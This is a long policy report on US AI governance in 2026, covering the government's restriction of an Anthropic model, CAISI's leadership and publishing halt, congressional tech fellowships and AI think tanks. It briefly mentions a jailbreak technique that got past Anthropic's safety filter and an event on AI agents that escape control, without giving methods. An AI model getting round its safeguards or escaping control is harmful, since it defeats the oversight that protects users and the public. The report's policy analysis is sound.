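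Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the decision to impose controls. But the only public account of that view is Anthropic's, because CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing.

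Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a "significant" amount of computing power. The computing power would ease one of CAISI's shortages but would make its testers depend on a company they test.

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" in a public post. OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

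OpenAI announced the request, but it is much less clear who in the government made it. The statements quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* refer only to "the US government" and mention no particular flaw in the model. On 8 July, twelve days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval.

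OpenAI could in theory have refused, but few companies would have tried to two weeks after the action against Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both concluded that the United States now had de facto licensing. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, so rival developers and the public cannot check whether officials treat every company alike.

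### CAISI's directors and its silence

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, and the White House had him removed after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His past work for a company that CAISI tests does raise a fair question about conflicts of interest, but that question already existed when he was appointed.

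Fall replaced him and resigned after about three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported the resignation on 21 July and found no stated reason for it. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job in addition to his own.

The order to stop publishing came within days of the June executive order, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The piece links the executive order's design to officials who wanted traditional national security agencies to take charge of AI security. The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June. In May, the Commerce Department had removed a page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

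Secrecy has a purpose here, since a detailed account of how testers got a model to hack a network could help other people do it. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold general scores, or evaluations of Chinese models that anyone can download. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked for CAISI's research to be published where possible. He noted that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Budd, 2026).

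Budd sent his protest to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only copied Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI. Later reporting suggests that Budd wrote to the right people. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men around April to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

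### Closer to the White House

In the same 12 October story, Reuters reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Losing three people is a large loss for such a small office. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report, based on two unnamed former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is not clear whether this was the October plan being carried out or a separate arrangement, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

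In October, Trump added another body, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He has also made one of its leaders, Jay Clayton, his "AI czar", responsible for coordinating AI work across the government. Little is public about any technical staff or budget the force has, or about whether it can hold back a model. Its members can still use the powers of their own departments, as Lutnick did in June. Clayton also oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, which may give the force a way to get classified test results.

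Supporters of the new arrangement think it fixes a problem. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. What happened in June supports this view, because CAISI had skilled staff and recent test results, but people elsewhere made the decision. Being closer to the president could also bring CAISI more money, and the British institute already has similar access to the prime minister.

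Critics fear that officials who want a model released, or want to punish its developer, will pressure the people testing it. An informal reporting line makes such pressure harder to detect because it may leave no record of what CAISI found before the White House decided. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to a president being able to decide in secret which companies may release a model. It warns that he could favour a company in which his family had invested.

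On the evidence so far, the critics have the stronger case. The public has already lost published findings, while nobody has pointed to a decision that CAISI's new access changed, though it could have influenced decisions in ways outsiders can't see. The administration could settle much of the argument by publishing a short summary of CAISI's findings after each decision, with the dangerous details removed.

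### What more staff could have fixed

Some of the failures came from a shortage of expertise. CISA had too few people, and agencies lacked guidance on how to use Mythos safely. The White House was losing advisers as the work grew. Sacks had stepped back, and Sriram Krishnan, another AI adviser, and Cairncross's head of policy were about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Government and industry also had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but a better-staffed CAISI, which has no stake in the ratings, could have developed one earlier.

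A shortage of expertise does not explain the central decision, though, because the government had capable testers at CAISI and the NSA, and Amazon's report gave them something specific to check. The government had no rule about whose finding counted, and hiring more evaluators would not have settled that. The executive order gave the NSA the job of judging hacking ability, Bessent led the response, Lutnick held the legal power, and CAISI had the civilian testers. Axios reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had been too slow.

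The government also had the power to act, since it removed a model from the market in an evening, but it had no procedure that set out what evidence officials needed, who had to review it and how a company could respond. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process written into law. That process would have to be fast, perhaps with a temporary order that lapses unless testers confirm the danger within a few days.

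The remaining failures came from the administration's own decisions. It removed Burns, stopped CAISI from publishing, kept the August framework secret and spent a year shrinking CISA. It could have ordered even a fully funded CAISI, with $84 million, to stop publishing. These decisions also reduce the expertise that funding is supposed to buy. CAISI lost two directors between April and July, and their short tenures could discourage experts from taking the job.

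## How fellowships place experts in government

A congressional office or federal agency avoids much of the delay of ordinary hiring when it takes a policy fellow, because it doesn't have to create a post and usually doesn't have to pay the salary.

Travis Moore founded TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in Congress, after needing a technologist's help himself. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, Moore (2021) recalled advising his boss on a cybersecurity bill in 2013. He found nobody on the congressional staff who could explain what anonymising data meant, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist.

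### From application to placement

TechCongress runs a ten-month fellowship for people with two to six years' experience and a year-long senior fellowship for people with at least eight. It had 865 applicants in the year to April 2021. It doesn't require government experience, but it looks for people who can explain technology to non-specialists and turns away those with a narrow policy agenda.

New fellows spend January learning how Congress works, and matching then takes about two and a half weeks. According to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*, the organisation emails the fellows' names and biographies to offices in both chambers. Offices choose whom to interview, and each can host one fellow. The process takes longer for fellows, who had to apply for the January 2027 class by 25 June 2026.

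According to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, early-career fellows receive $6,500 a month, and the congressional office they work in isn't allowed to add to this. A senior aide supervises the fellow, who researches policy, drafts bills and prepares hearings much as other staff do. TechCongress doesn't require supervisors to report back, so the office controls the work.

The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) bans private payment for official work but exempts fellowship programmes that mainly educate the fellow and give special interests no undue advantage. Members should not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor. The Senate applies a similar educational test and also requires supervisors to report who is paying the fellow.

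Offices want fellows because they need the help, which is in tension with the educational test. TechCongress will not send fellows to the same office two years in a row, because a fellow is not supposed to replace a paid employee. An office that depends on its fellow therefore has to hire that person or do without the help.

### The main programmes

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Fellows train remotely and part-time for ten weeks, and Horizon then pays them for one or two years. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that paying too much would attract people unwilling to live on a government salary afterwards. Most fellows earned $105,000 at the time. A notice carried by Rutgers University lists pay of $78,000 to more than $190,000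 for the 2027 class, so the best-paid fellows now earn about as much as employees at the top of the ordinary federal scale.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed fellows in government since 1973. Candidates need a doctorate or equivalent. More than 30 scientific societies also choose and pay their own fellows, whom AAAS helps to place. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, since renamed the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship, requires no technical background. Its fellows keep their existing jobs and attend weekly sessions.

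| Programme | Size | Length | Who pays | Where fellows work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 15 in 2026 | 10 or 12 months | Foundations and other donors, none above 25% of the budget | Congress |
| Horizon | 15 placed in Congress by about autumn 2025, plus others elsewhere | 1 to 2 years | Foundations and individual donors | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
| AAAS | 26 in the Senate in 2017–18, plus others elsewhere | 1 year | Scientific societies and other partners | Congress, agencies, courts |
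| Foundation for American Innovation | 20 in summer 2026 | 8 weeks, part-time | The foundation | Their existing jobs |

Nine of the 15 fellows in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* list AI among their subjects. Eight work for Democrats, six work for Republicans, and one is helping to modernise the House Appropriations Committee. Even if all 15 worked on AI, they could reach only a small fraction of Congress's 535 voting members.

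### Short courses

Several other programmes called fellowships are courses for people who already work in policy. The *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy met on Friday afternoons from 20 March to 1 May 2026, for at most seventeen and a half hours, compared with roughly 1,700 hours of work in a ten-month placement. The think tank R Street held evening sessions that summer on subjects such as AI and energy, according to its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. Stanford University's AI institute runs an annual boot camp for congressional staff, Transformer reports.

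A course reaches people with more authority than most fellows have, though it cannot turn a generalist into an engineer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lists 38 alumni, 15 of whom work in Congress, including the general counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee.

Sponsors can also spread their views through courses, without paying anybody's salary. The Foundation for American Innovation's course is openly for conservatives, and its *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* lists speakers including the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the government. An aide who attends hears from experts the sponsor chose, though for a few hours a week rather than every working day.

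### A nuclear society's fellow and an energy bill

Offices rarely disclose what a fellow contributed to a bill. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes one of the better-documented cases, which concerns nuclear power.

In early 2016, Benjamin Reinke joined the Senate energy committee as a fellow, with $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society. The committee was working on a large energy bill, which senators amended to include a separate nuclear research bill that the society had lobbied for. The combined bill would have let companies test experimental reactors at national laboratories and other Energy Department sites.

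Reinke wrote on the society's blog that he had already worked on the energy bill and "a number of associated amendments". When the bill passed the Senate that April, Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name. The bill did not become law because the two chambers never agreed on a final text. The committee later hired Reinke.

POGO concluded that the arrangement appeared to break Senate rules, which bar fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them. The society said it kept at arm's length from its fellows and followed the law. No public record shows which sections Reinke worked on. The nuclear amendment had wide support, so it might well have passed without him.

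A fellow can evidently do substantial work on a major bill within months of arriving. The conflict of interest is also hard to avoid, because many of the people who know most about reactors belong to organisations with a stake in them. The American Nuclear Society still sponsors fellows, and its *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* describes one who helped Senator Chris Coons's staff reintroduce a bill to let the nuclear regulator skip a licensing hearing that nobody had requested. The fellow helped revive an idea that Congress had been considering since 2008.

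There is less evidence that fellows have influenced AI bills. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

### How many fellows stay

By December 2025, 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows, or 27 per cent, had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Five of them made the move that year. One joined Senator Cynthia Lummis to work on AI and export controls, and another joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

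TechCongress' *About Us* reports that over two-thirds of fellows stay somewhere in the public sector. If both figures cover the same 130 people, more than 50 went to public jobs outside Congress. Others returned to industry. New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* mentions one early fellow who joined Microsoft's AI ethics team and another who became head of security for Google Chrome.

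Horizon reports that over 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The figure was once 100 per cent, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile written for donors. Because "policy" can include think tanks, a fellow who spends a year at one and then takes a job there could count towards Horizon's 90 per cent but would not count towards TechCongress's 27 per cent.

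These figures don't measure how long people stayed, which matters because staff turnover in Congress is high. They also don't measure how many would have entered government anyway. Horizon selects people who want public-service careers, so a high rate may reflect selection as much as the fellowship itself. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

A 2018 evaluation of TechCongress drew mainly on interviews with fellows and their supervisors. It treated the programme's success as evident from its placements, reputation and satisfied participants, and then examined what makes congressional staff effective. Satisfied supervisors are a good sign, but they have little reason to complain because their offices get an adviser for free.

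### Open Philanthropy's fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks (summarised for Fortune in Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for AI licensing. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

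Critics feared that these fellows would steer Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. The complaint resembles the earlier one about Eric Schmidt's money in the White House science office, but it is more about the funder's beliefs than its investments.

Horizon began as a project of Open Philanthropy, which recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 class. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave another $11.8 million in 2023. That was 39 per cent of the $30.1 million in grants that Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists from tax filings for 2022 to 2024. About $14 million more came through two organisations that pass on donations and need not name the donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much Horizon depends on any one person.

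Zwetsloot replied that he had run the project independently from the start, and that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon has placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. Many members of effective altruism, a charitable movement, fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the article reports that some fellows have published essays arguing against that view.

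Critics argue that a funder can influence policy without giving any instructions, by paying for more people who know and care about one set of risks. A balance between the parties answers a charge of partisanship, but not this criticism. But the senator chooses the fellow, assigns the work and can ignore the advice. Politico's reporting established that these fellows had access to important offices, though Lazzaro's summary gives no example of a decision that one of them changed.

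Congress's conflict-of-interest rules are a poor guide here because they suit companies better than foundations. A foundation concerned about AI makes no money from stricter limits on chip exports. But if the ban on benefiting a sponsor also covered advancing the sponsor's beliefs, Horizon's fellows could hardly work on AI.

### Company money and disclosure

Tim Stretton of POGO told the Washington Examiner that Horizon's programme amounts to the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon says it takes no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, and TechCongress has the same policy. Horizon has also made grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*.

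An older case shows why refusing company money matters. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* found that UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had kept at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year since 2006. In 2015, while UT-Battelle was paying a fellow in his office $168,000 a year, Alexander chaired the subcommittee that funds the laboratory and led an effort to exempt the national laboratories from a law on computer spending. Nothing public shows that the fellow worked on the exemption, but UT-Battelle had an obvious financial interest in it.

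A ban on company money doesn't remove every tie to industry, because fellows may come from AI companies and go back to them. Zwetsloot points out in response that former employees are sometimes among a company's sharper critics, but a fellow who hopes to return to a company has a reason to be careful about criticizing it. In 2021 Moore proposed a one-year ban on fellows lobbying their former offices, like the one that already applied to congressional staff.

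Disclosure would help with both kinds of influence, but Congress has handled it badly. POGO checked a directory of AAAS fellows placed in the Senate between 2008 and 2018 and found that only 30 per cent had filed both required ethics forms. In 2017–18 the rate was 50 per cent. The forms were not online, and the House did not require any. Compliance may have improved since 2018.

Even a completed form may list only the fellowship programme, not its donors. Moore wanted a public register showing each fellow's office, the amount paid and the original source of the money. It would cost little and let the public compare a fellow's funding with the bills the fellow's office introduced.

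### Whether Congress should hire them itself

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do some good, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". The people who run and fund the programmes largely agree. Zwetsloot calls fellowships "not a long-term solution by themselves", and Moore says in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that technical expertise "needs to live in-house". The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *TechCongress*, defines success as Congress no longer needing the programme.

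Congress could easily afford to hire 15 people. At $100,600 each, a stipend TechCongress has paid its senior fellows, they would cost about $1.5 million a year before benefits, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars House members receive each year to run their offices.

Free fellows could weaken the case for spending that money. An office with a good fellow has less reason to ask for a technical post that year, and party leaders can point to the fellows as evidence that Congress is getting help. Congress's response to TechCongress gives this worry some support. Its defence bill for fiscal 2020 authorised a Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Moore says followed his model. The Pentagon runs that programme, which also offers one-year places, so it added temporary staff without giving Congress permanent technical posts.

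Moore estimated in 2021 that fewer than 20 of Congress's nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. Offices have hired 35 fellows from TechCongress since its founding, a large number by comparison, even if some have left. Many offices might never have considered hiring an engineer if they had not first had one for free.

The second effect looks stronger, since Congress was neglecting technical hiring long before TechCongress sent its first fellows in 2016. The programmes could test this by checking whether offices that hosted a fellow later hired more technologists than offices that wanted a fellow but didn't get one. If the host offices didn't hire more, the fellowships would mainly be saving Congress money.

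## What think tanks do and how the newer ones work

Fellows usually leave an office after a year or two, but a think tank can work on one proposal for many years and take it to any interested office. American lawmakers rely on this outside help more than Canadian or German legislators do.

### Why Congress relies on them

Samuel Hammond, a Canadian at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls most of Canada's think tanks "little more than PO boxes with a landing page." Hammond (2026), in *Think Tanks Have Defeated Democracy*, attributes the contrast with the United States to how each country's political parties work. Canada's governing parties develop policy themselves and set up a temporary committee or hire consultants when they want outside ideas. American parties have few active members and weak control over their legislators, who win nominations in primary elections. A member of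 Congress can therefore take an independent position on almost anything, but has only a small staff to develop it. Many members turn to an outside group that shares their politics, such as the Cato Institute for libertarians or the Economic Policy Institute for allies of the trade unions.

German parties also use think tanks, but the arrangement differs from Washington's. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation develops policy for the Christian Democrats, gets over 95 per cent of its money from the government and has no direct rival within the party. Hammond thinks this keeps its work close to the party's needs but risks making it too deferential. An outsider whose idea the party leaders dislike has few other places to take it, whereas in Washington that person could try another congressional office or a federal agency.

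### The work behind a proposal

A think tank first has to choose a problem. The Institute for Progress asks whether solving it would matter, whether there is a chance to make progress now, and whether many other people are already working on it. The institute then does the research. During the debate over selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, for example, it estimated that American computing capacity in 2026 would be more than ten times China's if the United States exported no advanced chips. *Foreign Affairs* quoted the estimate, according to the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026). Officials also need to know what a proposal would cost, so the institute worked out its figure of $84 million a year for CAISI.

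Turning a recommendation into legal text often exposes gaps in it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) published a sample clause for a rule against exporting AI models with certain risky abilities. To keep compliance cheap, the rule would take effect only after the commerce secretary found that an automated tool could tell which models it covered, with error rates of no more than 1 per cent and a cost of no more than $10,000 per check. LawAI admitted that nothing in its draft would force a reluctant secretary to make that finding.

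Staff then brief officials and look for allies. On 24 August 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, LawAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) held an event on AI agents that escape control. Representative Suhas Subramanyam gave the opening speech, and Hugging Face's AI policy manager explained the technical side. Joint letters, like the one 26 organisations sent about CAISI's budget, show appropriators that a request has wide support.

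Think tanks keep working on a policy after the government adopts it. The AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and jobs, and the Foundation for American Innovation published a paper with options for how to do so, according to the foundation's *Quarterly Update Q4 2025*. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations, but much unfinished work on energy, infrastructure and procurement.

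### Flexible money and authors who sell their own ideas

In *Devaluing the Think Tank*, Troy (2012) presents a 1971 episode as the start of think tanks' move from detached research to advocacy. The American Enterprise Institute had studied the costs and benefits of a supersonic transport aircraft, but its report reached congressional offices a few days after the Senate had voted 51 to 46 against funding the project. When Paul Weyrich, a Senate aide, asked why the report had not come sooner, the institute's president replied that the institute "didn't want to try to affect the outcome of the vote." Weyrich was shocked, and two years later he helped found the Heritage Foundation.

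Caleb Watney, then co-head of the Institute for Progress, and Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation went further in April 2026 on Schneider's podcast episode *The Think Tank New Breed (IFP + FAI)* (2026). They argued that a think tank should judge itself by its counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. By that test, a widely read paper supporting a bill that would have passed anyway had no impact.

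They also criticised funding tied to particular projects. A project grant commits researchers to a subject chosen months or years earlier, but a policy window, a short period in which large changes become possible, may open on a different subject. Few donors could have planned in 2025 for the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Institute for Progress' *Team* page reports that most of its money has no such conditions, so staff can change subjects quickly.

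Watney and Bodach want the person who wrote a proposal to promote it on Capitol Hill too. The author can answer on the spot when an aide asks whether a cheaper version would work, which a press officer probably can't do. But authors who spend the week in meetings do less research, and after promoting a plan for months, they may be slow to see that it is wrong. The older separation between research and promotion gave some protection against this.

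The two also rely on young staff to act as policy entrepreneurs, people who develop a proposal, build support for it and push it through when the chance comes. Think tanks began moving away from academic credentials long ago. The Wilson Quarterly (2012) cites a study of representative think tanks in which 53 per cent of scholars at those founded before 1960 had doctorates, compared with 13 per cent at those founded after 1980. A doctorate matters less in AI policy than in some fields, because a young engineer may know more about current models than a professor of public policy. But young staff are less likely to have seen an agency spoil a good plan.

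### Working with both parties or one

The Institute for Progress tries to "pull the rope sideways" by looking for policy changes that neither party is fighting over, such as better ways to fund science. The phrase comes from tug of war, where a sideways pull meets less resistance than a pull for either side.

The Foundation for American Innovation builds support on the right. According to its *About* page, it generally takes no position as an organisation and lets its staff disagree in public. Conservatives who want strict limits on AI can therefore work alongside others who want few. A separate organisation, FAI Action, does its lobbying. The foundation grew quickly after Republicans regained the White House. Its revenue rose from $5 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2025, and the energy secretary and the director of the Office of Personnel Management both spoke at its 2025 gala, according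 to *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026).

A party's think tank can gain or lose a great deal in one election. Troy's example is the Progressive Policy Institute, which typically had fewer than ten scholars but developed ideas that President Clinton adopted, including the national service programme AmeriCorps. The Democratic takeover of the House in January 2027 will be an early test for the foundation. The Institute for Progress should adapt to such changes more easily. Its weakness is that some important questions, such as whether federal law should override state AI laws, may have no answer that avoids the partisan divide.

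The two organisations are also connected, despite their different strategies. Zach Graves of the foundation sits on the institute's board, as does Daniel Correa, who runs the Federation of American Scientists. Coefficient Giving has funded both the institute and the foundation. When these groups agree on a proposal, their opinions are therefore not entirely independent.

### How X-Labs became policy

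One of the Institute for Progress's proposals has become a federal programme. Watney argued in *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* (2025) that the government should fund independent research laboratories as whole organisations. Most federal science money goes to individual university researchers for particular projects, which works poorly for large teams and expensive equipment. In December 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main federal funder of science, announced a similar programme called Tech Labs. It launched the programme in 2026 under the name Watney had used, X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years.

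| | Watney's 2025 proposal | NSF's programme in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for each lab | $10–50 million a year | $10–50 million a year |
| Length | Seven years, with at most 70 per cent of labs renewed | Nine-month trial, then two to three years |
| Number of labs | At least 20 | A handful |
| Agencies | NSF, National Institutes of Health, Energy Department | NSF |
| Main purpose | Mostly basic science | Technologies that companies could develop |
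| Legal route | Flexible contracts, no new law | Flexible contracts, no new law |

NSF's funding averages $150 million a year, enough for three to fifteen labs at a time. Watney's 20 labs would have cost at least $200 million. One of the first subjects was scientific instruments, including imaging that uses AI, and NSF has said it intends to fund seven teams for the trial phase. It later invited proposals on AI for physical systems.

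The idea is older than Watney's paper. In 2020 Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed "focused research organisations", independent teams that would each work on one problem for a limited time. They meant the proposal for federal agencies, but the agencies were not ready for it, according to Correa (2026) in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*. Philanthropists paid for ten such organisations instead. In January 2022 the Institute for Progress published an essay in which Ben Reinhardt argued for funding organisations rather than projects. Later that year, the CHIPS and Science Act gave NSF a technology directorate with the power to sign flexible contracts.

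NSF has not said how much it drew on Watney's ideas. NSF (2025) credited "emerging and established think tanks" along with science policy experts, official commissions and the wider scientific community. Correa writes that Watney's thinking "nudged" the programme along. Correa had supported the 2020 proposal, so he had some reason to play down Watney's part, though as a member of the institute's board he also had a reason to praise it. In *NSF to issue large, 'flexible' grants to nontraditional teams* (2026), Watney told APS News that the idea had been "bubbling up in the ecosystem for a little bit."

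The matching details are better evidence than any of these statements. NSF chose the same range of funding within months of Watney's paper, and later replaced its own name for the programme with his. This isn't conclusive, since he could have taken the range from conversations with officials. The institute can reasonably claim to have influenced the programme's size and form, and probably to have made it happen sooner. But the idea didn't originate there, and NSF might well have tried something similar within a few years, because the law and ten working examples were already in place.

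Adoption also doesn't show that the policy is good. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called it a "terrible idea" in Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'*. He believes the administration is cutting basic research to fund an experiment, and the magazine reports that other parts of NSF could lose up to 30 per cent of their budgets. Correa replies that the money comes from the technology directorate's own budget. The MIT economist Pierre Azoulay doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent labs. He is a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Progress, a sign that the institute tolerates disagreement.

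### Why credit is hard to check

Several organisations can claim credit for the same policy. The Institute for Progress' *AI Action Plan Database* (2025) counts more than 4,700 recommendations that the administration received before it wrote its AI Action Plan, or about 46 for each of the 103 in the plan. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says the plan's provisions on research priorities and on verifying the location of AI chips reflect its recommendations. The Roots of Progress Institute, which trains writers, cites the plan as a sign of its influence because one of its fellows, Dean Ball, helped draft it. Both organisations may have influenced the plan, but neither account shows what it would have contained without them.

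Adoption rates are no better as a measure of influence, because a think tank can achieve a high rate by recommending what a president already wants to do. The Heritage Foundation gave the incoming Reagan administration more than 2,000 recommendations, and Troy reports that the administration had adopted over 60 per cent of them by the end of Reagan's second term. The most famous recommendation was an across-the-board tax cut, which Reagan had already promised in his campaign.

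Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) reports that in 2025 members of parliament mentioned it 224 times in debates and government documents cited it 614 times. These counts have the advantage that outsiders can check them. But ministers may cite a study to defend decisions they made before reading it, and a private conversation can change a bill without producing a citation.

Funders' judgements can be biased towards the think tanks they support. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) praises the Institute for Progress's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact." Coefficient Giving was an early supporter of the institute and had just hired its co-founder. It may be right about the record, but it did not explain how it made the assessment.

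Think tanks could cheaply produce better evidence of their influence. Before starting a campaign, staff could write down what they expect to happen without it, and later publish the forecast alongside the result, even if the campaign failed. An outside researcher could ask the officials involved what changed their minds. Researchers could also use the database of 4,700 recommendations to check whether a policy contains a distinctive detail that only one group proposed, which is better evidence of influence than an idea that dozens of groups sent in. The interviews would still be necessary, because officials sometimes invite a friendly group to propose what they already plan to do.

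### The AI policy field in 2026

Nobody has published a full list of the organisations in the field and their positions. The project *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* aims to produce one but is still testing its map. Most of the better-known groups are small. The Institute for Progress lists 24 staff, seven of whom have technology policy in their job titles. The Foundation for American Innovation has more than 30 full-time staff and 27 non-resident fellows, who also cover energy and other subjects. LawAI grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

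| Organisation | Main work on AI | Political position |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Government testing, chips, research funding | Works with both parties |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Frontier AI, energy, training for policy staff | Conservative |
| America First Policy Institute | Government hiring and use of AI | Close to President Trump |
| R Street Institute | Limited regulation | Free-market |
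| LawAI | Legal research and sample legal text | No declared party |
| IAPS | Chip smuggling, data centre security | No declared party |
| CSIS | Security and competition with China | Takes no policy positions |
| CNAS | Security and preparation for advanced AI | Non-partisan, with founders from Democratic administrations |
| Center for American Progress | Limits on presidential power over AI companies | Left |

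Other groups mainly develop talent and do research. GovAI, which began ten years ago, runs talent programmes and studies AI governance, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Many think tanks work on national security and chips. IAPS has studied chip smuggling, CSIS has testified to Congress about Chinese AI, and in October 2026 the Institute for Progress published a plan to double America's lead over China by the end of 2027. Some experts also contribute to more than one organization. For example, Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress co-wrote a report on automated AI research for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

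Work on how AI affects employees and consumers looks thinner, though the foundation's paper on the Labor Department's research hub is one exception. The mapping project names five organisations under AI safety, but under labour it lists only the general categories of unions, creative guilds and advocacy groups. Fewer groups on the left than on the right take part in debates about frontier models, at least among those that have published detailed plans for CAISI. None of the organisations in the table specialises in checking whether the others' policies worked.

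Think tanks sometimes close after a success. William Kristol founded the Project for the Republican Future after Clinton's victory in 1992, and it helped unite Republicans against the president's health plan. It closed in 1995, when Kristol and others left to start a magazine. Empower America, founded at about the same time as the Project, merged into another group in 2004. Both predate the AI policy field, but they show that an organisation can do its work in a few years and that a young one may depend heavily on its founders.

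### DeepSeek and the risk of a shared blind spot

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, and American technology shares fell sharply. Brian Chau, who has founded an AI start-up, blames the surprise on the capital's isolation from AI researchers in *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (Chau, 2025). He wrote in his newsletter, From the New World, that he never heard DeepSeek mentioned in Washington in 2024. He estimates that common knowledge among researchers and companies takes about two years to reach the city.

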